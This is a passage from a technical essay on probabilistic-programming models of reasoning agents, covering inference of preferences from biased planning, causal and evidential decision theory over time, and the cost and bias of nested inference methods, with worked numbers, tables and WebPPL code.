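The first result is the clearest, but participants had already seen walks that suggested a preference for the café, and temptation was on the list they rated. In the second experiment, which gave neither hint, they mentioned temptation less. This fits the model, because only a narrow range of utilities makes a time-inconsistent agent take exactly these routes.

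The third result can't show that most people infer a preference for the café. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 points either way, and that range already includes an even split. For 50 people who each answer once, a 95% margin would be about 14 points. The result does count against the idea that people simply take the more frequent choice to be the preferred one, since nearly everyone would then have answered donuts.

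All three experiments also measure agreement with human judges, who may be wrong about Bob. Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority for future work.

The problem with assuming optimality is easier to see in the procrastination example. The textbook compares two observers who watch an agent wait day after day and then work at the last chance. One assumes an optimal agent with some noise, and the other allows for naive discounting. With two days left, the first observer has concluded that the agent doesn't care about the task and gives a probability of 0.005 that it will do the work at the last minute, while the second gives about 0.2. When the agent does the work, the first observer reverses its view and concludes that the reward is large and the agent extremely erratic. The second raises its estimate of the reward and barely changes its estimate of the noise.

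In a talk on the same research, Evans and colleagues consider someone who promises to comment on a friend's paper but still hasn't done so after seven days. Both kinds of observer infer that this person places a low value on helping, but the observer that assumes optimality infers a lower value. That observer also infers a lot of noise, since an optimal agent would make the promise only if it were going to keep it.

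Other shortcuts in planning mislead an observer in the same way. Suppose an agent can choose chocolate or try an unknown option that might be champagne, and it takes the chocolate. The more turns it has left, the more an optimal agent would gain from exploring, so an observer who assumes optimality infers that the agent likes chocolate a lot. An observer who allows for agents that look only a few steps ahead can instead infer that the agent may not have considered the later benefits of exploring.

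These successes depend on the observer's hypotheses including the right bias. An observer that does not consider short-sighted planning would repeat the earlier mistake about the chocolate, even with a perfect model of discounting. There is also some doubt about what k measures. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) find nearly the same hyperbolic pattern in tasks that require similar calculations but involve no delay. The pattern grows stronger when they make the tasks more complex. This suggests that part of people's apparent impatience is difficulty with the calculation, so a value of k learned from one kind of decision may not carry over to an easier one.

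### Is today's act evidence about tomorrow's?

The recursive agent predicts its next action by running its own code. It could also treat what it does today as evidence about what it will do later. Suppose one person in twenty waits every day, while 30% of the others wait on day 1 and then do the work on day 2. An agent faces the ten-day task with the same numbers as before, but doesn't know which kind of person it is.

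Working today is worth 0.50. If the agent leaves the chance of being a hopeless case at 5%, waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.547 = 0.52, so it waits. If it takes waiting as evidence, the chance rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.285) = 15%, waiting is worth only 0.47, and it works today. The hidden trait plays the part of the lesion, and the two calculations are CDT and EDT again. (The example is original.)

Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to sequences of actions. Write h for the history of actions and observations so far, a for the next action, and e for the observation that follows it, which carries a utility u(e). All the theories share one recursion:

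V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | …) [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with the agent's policy after e. The theories differ in what replaces the dots, and mainly in the resulting belief about the hidden state s.

| Theory | Probability of the next observation | Belief about s |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | e given h and a | s given h and a |
| Policy-evidential | e given h, a and all later actions in the plan | s given h, a and all later actions in the plan |
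| Causal | e given h and do(a) | s given h |

EDT has two versions for planning over time because the agent can treat as evidence either its next action or all the actions it plans to take. CDT has only one, since Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the later actions as well changes nothing, because an action set by intervention is not evidence about its usual causes.

They also require the policy to be best at every point by the agent's own measure, so the agent never plans something it would later refuse to do. This makes all three agents sophisticated, like Bob on his walk. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. Both evidential agents refuse, as Bob avoids the donut shop, because they know they would take both boxes after seeing inside. In another version, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract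 that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent signs because it expects $700,000 if it does and $501,000 if it doesn't.

Each of the three theories gives a different plan for a longer version of the parasite problem. The infection rate (50%), petting rates (80% and 20%) and payoffs (−10 for illness, +1 for petting) stay the same. A doctor will now cure the infection for a fee of 4. An agent that skips the doctor always meets a kitten if healthy, but only one time in five if infected.

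| Theory | Value of skipping the doctor | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | −4.29 | see the doctor; would not pet a kitten |
| Policy-evidential | −3.55 | skip the doctor; don't pet |
| Causal | −4.40 | see the doctor; would pet a kitten |

Seeing the doctor is worth −4 in every case. For the action-evidential agent, skipping the doctor is no evidence about whether it is ill. If it skips, it falls ill at once with probability 0.4 and otherwise meets a kitten. Leaving the kitten alone is evidence against illness, but this agent can use that evidence only after it meets the kitten. The policy-evidential agent uses it in advance, because its policy is not to pet a kitten if it meets one.

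However, that last result depends on an odd detail of the model. An agent that falls ill without meeting a kitten takes a second, meaningless action, which has an even chance of matching the plan, so the model discards half of the runs in which an infected agent meets no kitten. Without this action, skipping the doctor is worth −5.12 and the policy-evidential agent sees the doctor too. Most infected agents never meet a kitten, so a plan not to pet one can't rule them out, but it does rule out a fifth of the healthy agents.

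A program can express the intended reasoning more directly by drawing the disposition first:

```
var infected = flip(0.5);
var wouldPet = flip(infected ? 0.8 : 0.2);
condition(!wouldPet);
```

The condition now applies whether or not a kitten turns up. The probability of infection falls to 20%, skipping the doctor is worth −2, and the agent skips it, as Everitt and colleagues say it should. (The recalculation and this repair are original.)

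### Which theory the recursive code follows

The code of Evans and colleagues, like the one-shot softmax agent, is causal in form because it takes the action as an argument. When the agent knows the complete state of the world, the causal and action-evidential formulas are the same, so the distinction hardly matters.

The label matters when part of the state is hidden. The agent then carries a belief p(s) and updates it on each observation o:

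p(s | o) ∝ p(s) p(o | s)

The agent's next action doesn't appear in this formula, which again fits the causal theory. Its past actions don't appear as evidence either, whereas the causal agent of Everitt and colleagues conditions on its whole history, including its own actions. Suppose an agent petted a kitten yesterday and has no symptoms yet. Under their causal theory, it should now think it is 80% likely to have the parasite and pay a doctor up to 8. The WebPPL agent still thinks the chance is 50% and would pay at most 5. To implement the full causal theory, a programmer has to add a line that conditions on each past action through a model of how such agents behave.

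The naive procrastinator lacks the same knowledge. After waiting eight times, it still forecasts its behaviour with `agent(next, delay + 1)`, because the code never compares its forecasts with its past choices. If it ran the observer's query on those choices, it would learn that it discounts hyperbolically and could then predict its behaviour with `agent(next, 0)`.

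## What nested inference costs and when its estimates are right

The agents so far were small enough for a computer to list every run of every query. This takes too long for larger agents, and replacing the full list with random samples can change an agent's preferences.

Both problems come from the normaliser, the total weight that a query divides by so that its probabilities sum to one. An ordinary query has a single normaliser, so a sampler can compare two runs without computing it. Zhang and Amin point out that a nested query generally has a different normaliser in each run of the outer query. In the widget factory, the tester's query divided by 0.85 when the threshold was 0.3 and by 0.35 when it was 0.5. Leaving out that division gave the wrong answer, 0.57. The outer query therefore needs the inner query's finished answer for every threshold it tries.

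Chandra and colleagues note that, as a result, no single Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and their dependencies) can represent the whole story if Zoe chooses Tuesday's bar using what she inferred on Monday about Ali's job.

### Counting the calls

In encoding B of Newcomb's problem, `agent(depth)` evaluates two acts, and each evaluation calls `agent(depth - 1)`. One call at depth n therefore leads to 2ⁿ calls at depth 0. But every call at the same depth returns the same distribution, so a programmer can wrap the function in `cache` and compute the distribution at each depth only once.

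| Depth | Calls without caching (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) | Calls with caching (n + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63 | 6 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 11 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 21 |

Caching is safe here even though the agent chooses at random, because the function returns a whole distribution rather than a single draw.

The planner that predicts its future selves takes more computation. Its `expUtility` function first calls `agent`, which evaluates every option to predict the next action, and then evaluates each possible next action again. With two actions and no randomness in the world, every extra step multiplies the work by four. With caching, the work depends only on how many different combinations of state, action and delay can occur.

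Caching helps only if inputs repeat. An agent whose input is a belief, such as a probability of 0.617 that the noodle shop is open, may never receive the same input twice.

Caching also requires a distribution to store, but a Church query returns only a single sample. If Alice and Bob's meeting game runs entirely by rejection sampling, with Alice at depth 10, she gets an answer only when twenty draws of a bar, one for each level of reasoning, all agree. This has probability 0.55²⁰ + 0.45²⁰, so one sample of her choice takes about 153,000 calls to `bob(0)` on average. With caching, twenty queries give the exact distribution.

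### Turning a program into equations

Caching fails if a call leads back to itself with the same inputs, because the program then needs the answer before it has computed it. This happens with random stopping, where Bob has a 10% chance of following his habit and otherwise thinks about Alice, who thinks about Bob.

*A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2012) solves this by recording how the answers depend on one another before computing any of them. The algorithm explores the program, and when a call repeats, it adds a reference to the earlier call instead of running it again. This produces a system of equations with one unknown for each possible return value of each call.

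They treat a condition as a rejection loop. Let a be the probability that Alice goes to the popular bar, b the probability that Bob does, and c Bob's probability when he stops to think about Alice. The equations for the meeting game are then

a = 0.55b + [0.55(1 − b) + 0.45b] a

c = 0.55a + [0.55(1 − a) + 0.45a] c

b = 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9c

In the first line, 0.55b is the probability that both are at the popular bar. The bracket is the probability that they miss each other. If they do, Alice's query starts again and returns the popular bar with probability a. The second line is the corresponding equation for Bob.

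Three equations describe the endless chain of reasoning. The algorithm groups equations that depend on each other in a loop, and solves each group after the groups it depends on. One way to solve a loop is to guess a value and substitute repeatedly. A guess of 0.55 for b leads to 0.64, then 0.71, and eventually to the 0.88 for Bob and 0.90 for Alice given earlier.

Stuhlmüller and Goodman tested their algorithm on a model of how listeners interpret "some". Its computing time grew linearly with the depth of reasoning, while that of the samplers they compared it with grew exponentially. The algorithm also reuses calculations across agents. In a version of the blue-eyed islanders puzzle with some randomness, all islanders with the same eye colour do the same calculation on a given day, so the algorithm does it only once.

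Even so, exact inference was feasible only for small tribes, and the plotted example has four islanders. The method requires discrete random choices, because every possible return value needs its own unknown in the equations. The equations may also have more than one solution, in which case they don't determine an answer.

### Samples inside samples

If there are too many cases to list, a programmer can estimate the inner answer from M random samples and repeat this for each of N outer samples. Statisticians call this nested Monte Carlo. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, study quantities of the form

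E[f(y, E[φ(y, z)])]

For Tom, y is a restaurant, z is a meal, φ gives the meal's utility, and f exponentiates the average utility to get a weight.

They prove a bound on the mean squared error that shrinks like 1/N + 1/M if f is Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the inner average changes f by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The bound shrinks like 1/N + 1/M² if f is also continuously differentiable with a bounded second derivative. Exponentiating satisfies both conditions when utilities have a limited range, as Tom's do. Taking the higher of two expected utilities satisfies only the first, because the maximum has a kink where the two are equal.

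Either way, if M stays fixed, taking more outer samples will generally not bring the error to zero. The estimate is biased because applying a curved function to a noisy average gives, on average, a different result from applying it to the true average.

With T samples in total, the best split in the smooth case makes N proportional to M². The table shows that with further nesting, estimates improve more slowly as T grows. Its sample counts follow from the convergence rates.

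| Levels of nesting | Squared error, smooth f | Extra samples for a tenfold smaller error | Squared error, Lipschitz f | Extra samples for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T^(−1) | 100 times | T^(−1) | 100 times |
| 1 | T^(−2/3) | 1,000 times | T^(−1/2) | 10,000 times |
| 2 | T^(−1/2) | 10,000 times | T^(−1/3) | 1 million times |
| 3 | T^(−2/5) | 100,000 times | T^(−1/4) | 100 million times |

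Rainforth and colleagues also identify cases where the estimate converges at the ordinary rate. If f is linear, the two averages merge into one and a single inner sample is enough. If y can take only a few values, the programmer can treat each value as a separate problem and pool all the samples for that value.

### Tom with too few samples

The bias can reverse a preference. Suppose Tom's softmax program has alpha = 1 and estimates each restaurant's expected utility from M sampled meals, with fresh meals in every outer run. With unlimited outer runs, a restaurant's weight is the average of exp((U₁ + … + U_M) / M), where U₁ to U_M are the utilities of the sampled meals. The meals are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

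E[exp((U₁ + … + U_M) / M)] = E[exp(U / M)]^M

At M = 10, E[exp(U / 10)] for the Italian restaurant is 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.6 × 1.82 + 0.2 × 2.23 = 1.612, and its tenth power is 118. For the French restaurant, the expectation is 1.770 and its tenth power is 301.

| Inner samples M | Italian weight | French weight | Chance of French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 838 | 512 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 528 | 433 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 392 | 401 | 0.51 |
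| 10 | 118 | 301 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 30 | 213 | 0.88 |
| limit | 24.5 | 200.3 | 0.89 |

With one inner sample, the program is the same as the flat one, in which Tom prefers the Italian restaurant. His preference switches at three samples. The programmer couldn't detect the error from the output, because adding outer runs makes the wrong answer look more precise.

For large M, the log of a restaurant's weight is approximately

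alpha × EU + alpha² × Var(U) / (2M)

The second term is a bonus for variance, so an agent with too few samples favours risky options. The Italian restaurant's utilities have a variance of 44 and the French restaurant's 12.5, so the error favours the Italian one. In Ortega and Braun's terms, M samples give chance a β of alpha / M instead of zero. An agent with a higher alpha therefore needs more samples. At alpha = 10, Tom needs about 29 samples to prefer the French restaurant. With ten, he goes there less than 1% of the time, although he would almost always go there under the exact program.

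Tom is choosing between only two restaurants, so he can estimate each average once, from all the meals sampled so far, and apply the softmax formula to the two results. The error then falls at the ordinary rate.

### Three ways to nest a query

An estimate is consistent if it converges to the right answer as the computer does more work. In *Nesting Probabilistic Programs*, Rainforth (2018) distinguishes three kinds of nesting and asks which still give consistent estimates when the number of inner samples is fixed.

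| Kind of nesting | What the outer query takes from the inner one | Example | Is a fixed number enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested inference | a draw from its distribution | Alice samples Bob's bar | generally not |
| Nested conditioning | its normaliser, used as a weight | Zoe weights a bar by her chance of avoiding Ali | yes |
| Estimates as variables | an average, used in any formula | Tom exponentiates an expected utility | generally not |

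The examples are additions to Rainforth's scheme. Zoe's program is safe because `factor(Math.log(pAvoid))` multiplies the weight of a run by `pAvoid` itself. If she estimates this probability from a single imagined evening, the estimate is 0 or 1, but it is right on average, and the outer query averages these estimates. With nested conditioning, the programmer should keep the number of inner samples fixed, since increasing it slows the outer sampling without improving the convergence rate.

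Two kinds of inner query are exceptions. One has only a few possible inputs, as in the meeting game, where the only input is the depth. The other produces exact draws. Church's rejection sampler does this, so its nested answers are correct in the long run, although the time per sample grows exponentially with depth.

Most systems use approximate samplers for the inner query, and Rainforth found that they did so incorrectly. In the main test, Rainforth ran a small nested program in Anglican, a probabilistic language built on Clojure, and compared the output with a reference calculation that used 5 million outer samples and 1,000 inner ones. Anglican's answer was close to what the program would have produced if the inner query had ignored its data. Anglican performed only one accept-or-reject step in each inner call, which is equivalent to fixing M at 2. *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* also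 cites a similar fault that Martyn Plummer found in the statistical packages WinBUGS and OpenBUGS. The textbook *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) describes the languages of the time as handling nested models in much this naive way.

Rainforth's remedy is to increase the number of inner samples during the run, so that the nth outer sample uses about √n of them. The program never has to revise its early samples, which would be awkward once they have been returned to the user. For the same total work, the long-run bias is at most twice that of ordinary nested Monte Carlo, and the variance is lower. With this change, the test program's output matched the reference.

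A poker example shows how the number of inner samples affects strategy. The first player decides how much to bet, and the second infers the strength of the first player's hand from the size of the bet. With one inner sample, the simulated opponent in effect ignores the bet, so any bet with a weak hand appears worse than folding or calling. With 1,500, the opponent treats a bet as a sign of strength and folds more often. This makes betting worthwhile even with a very weak hand, and a medium-sized bluff works best.

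### A chase through Bremen

Nested sampling can also control an agent that moves and replans. *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018) simulates a chaser looking for a runner on a map of Bremen. The chaser doesn't know where the runner started or where it is heading. It can see 45 degrees ahead, except where buildings block its view.

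Before each move, the chaser samples possible routes and imagines runners for each one. Each imagined runner imagines a chaser heading to a random place, and prefers routes on which that chaser would rarely see it. The chaser itself prefers routes that would keep the runner in sight for as long as possible.

Seaman and colleagues compared this chaser with one that expects a naive runner, who doesn't take the chaser into account. They ran each pairing 50 times and counted how often the chaser detected the runner.

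| | Naive runner | Evasive runner |
|---|---|---|
| Chaser expects a naive runner | 49 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Chaser expects an evasive runner | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

The simpler chaser tends to wait in the centre of the map, where most short routes cross, so the evasive runner goes around the edge. A chaser with one more level of reasoning expects this, which raises the detection rate from 36% to 56%. The gain is about twice its standard error, so the evidence that the extra level helps is only moderate. The extra level did not reduce detections of naive runners.

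Another experiment tested seven ways to divide a fixed total of 2,048 imagined runners per step, from 2,048 chaser routes with one runner each to 4 routes with 512 runners each. More runners per route generally made the estimated weights steadier, but using very few routes made them less reliable.

However, Seaman and colleagues average exp(reward) over the imagined runners for each route, as Tom's flat program did with meals, instead of exponentiating the average reward. They explain the difference and correctly note that their method is valid for any number of runners, but adding runners doesn't remove the agent's preference for gambles.

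Tolpin and Dobkin object that the method conditions each level of reasoning on a single sample from the level below, as if one agent knew what the other would do. In their example, Alice wants to avoid Bob, gets a reward of 1 if she does, and likes both bars equally. Bob goes to the first bar 55% of the time. Alice should always choose the second, which gives her an expected reward of 0.55. They say that the method instead has her choose the second bar 55% of the time and computes her reward as 1, because she can always pick the bar that Bob didn't choose in the sample.

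How much this matters depends on alpha, which their example leaves out:

| Alpha | Second bar, exponentiating the average | Second bar, averaging the exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.523 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 100 | nearly 1 | 0.55 |

Their figures are right for a decisive Alice, but an Alice with alpha = 1 behaves almost identically under both methods. The objection also does not affect the detection rates, because those count what happened in simulated chases rather than what the chaser forecast. The objection suggests that a chaser who averaged first might do better, though that chaser would have Tom's bias if they imagined only a few runners.

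### What a nested program means

All these methods assume that there is a right answer to converge to. This isn't obvious when queries call each other without a depth limit, because some runs may never end and each normaliser may depend on others that are also unfinished.

Zhang and Amin prove that such programs have a definite meaning. They give the program a budget of n steps and calculate both the total weight of the runs that have returned a value and the total weight of all runs that the program hasn't ruled out, including unfinished ones. As the budget grows, the first total can only rise and the second can only fall, so both converge. This is difficult to prove because the inner normalisers also change with the budget, and the weight of an individual run can rise and fall forever even though the totals converge. Zhang and Amin checked their core results with the proof assistant Coq.

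The theorem doesn't guarantee that a program finishes. It requires every score to multiply a run's weight by at most 1, which rules out calling `factor` with a positive number. A softmax agent can meet this requirement by subtracting a constant from all its utilities.

Their other main result is a method for proving two pieces of code equivalent, meaning that swapping one for the other inside any larger program never changes the distribution of results. They use it to show that the meeting game doesn't need nested queries. Alice's choice has the same distribution if the programmer deletes the inner queries and applies all the conditions to a single program.

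This works because Alice passes Bob's function a depth but not her own draw. Bob's normaliser is therefore the same in all her runs and cancels. At depth 10, the flat program draws twenty bars and keeps the run if they all agree, which gives the odds of (11/9)²⁰ found earlier. The shortcut fails in the widget factory, where the outer query passes the threshold to the tester. *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (2025) also uses the meeting game to illustrate algebraic rules for removing inner normalisation.

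A programmer who can prove two programs equivalent can safely use the faster one. Zhang and Amin compare two robot planners that differ only in whether some lines are inside a nested query or just outside it. The robots find equally good routes, but WebPPL takes much longer to run one of the planners.

### Newer exact and learned methods

Recent exact methods extend the idea of solving equations. In *Exact Inference for Nested Discrete Probabilistic Programs*, Pontiggia, Bartocci and Chiari translate a program into a finite-state machine with a stack that records which queries are still open. When a condition fails, the machine unwinds the stack to the start of the innermost query and tries again. The probabilities of the machine's possible results satisfy a system of polynomial equations. The solutions can be irrational, so their tool, POPAlyzer, computes lower and upper bounds as tight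 as the user wants.

*Model Checking Probabilistic Operator Precedence Automata* (2024) tests POPAlyzer on a meeting game with random stopping, a design it describes as making Bob forgetful. POPAlyzer solved the 1,236 equations in under a second and gave one outcome a probability of 0.610. WebPPL's enumeration ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes, as expected with unlimited recursion. Its rejection sampler, with the default of 100 samples per query, ran out of memory in seven of eleven attempts and gave answers between 0.52 and 0.62 in the other four. On a decision problem with several agents, where the recursion ends, both WebPPL methods failed and POPAlyzer again took less than a second.

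The comparison covers two preliminary examples and doesn't include a WebPPL program with caching. The method also requires every variable to have a finite number of values. It allows only all-or-nothing conditions, so a softmax agent would need its weights rewritten as probabilities of success, as in Cooper's method.

Other tools give up some features for speed. *noDice* (2026) compiles programs into logical formulas and lets the programmer leave some choices open. It finds the highest probability of a given result over all the ways of making those choices. If Sally's button were an open choice, noDice would return the 90% she gets by always pressing b, rather than the 82% she gets by matching. But noDice has no loops or recursion, and Pontiggia and colleagues note that Dice, which noDice extends, has no nested queries.

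According to *Type-Directed Discretization of Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2026), no known exact inference system handles continuous draws, unlimited recursion and functions that take other functions as inputs together. The paper's tool, SLICE, automatically replaces continuous draws with discrete ones. If the resulting program has finitely many states, a model checker can compute its probabilities exactly.

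*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) avoids the inner inference altogether. Its method, ROTE, uses a language model to propose short Python programs that might produce another agent's observed behaviour. Each program predicts one action for each situation. ROTE gives that action probability 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other actions. It then reweights the programs by how well they fit the agent's past actions and combines the predictions of the best ones.

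Suppose there are two possible actions and ε = 0.1. A program that predicted eight of ten past actions then gets 9³ = 729 times as much weight as one that predicted five. Checking a program only requires running it, whereas an observer who inverts a planner has to solve a planning problem for every goal it considers. But a script that fits Sally's past button presses need not contain her goal. If someone swapped the buttons, an observer who had inferred that she wants a cookie could predict her next press, but a script that just presses b would get it wrong.
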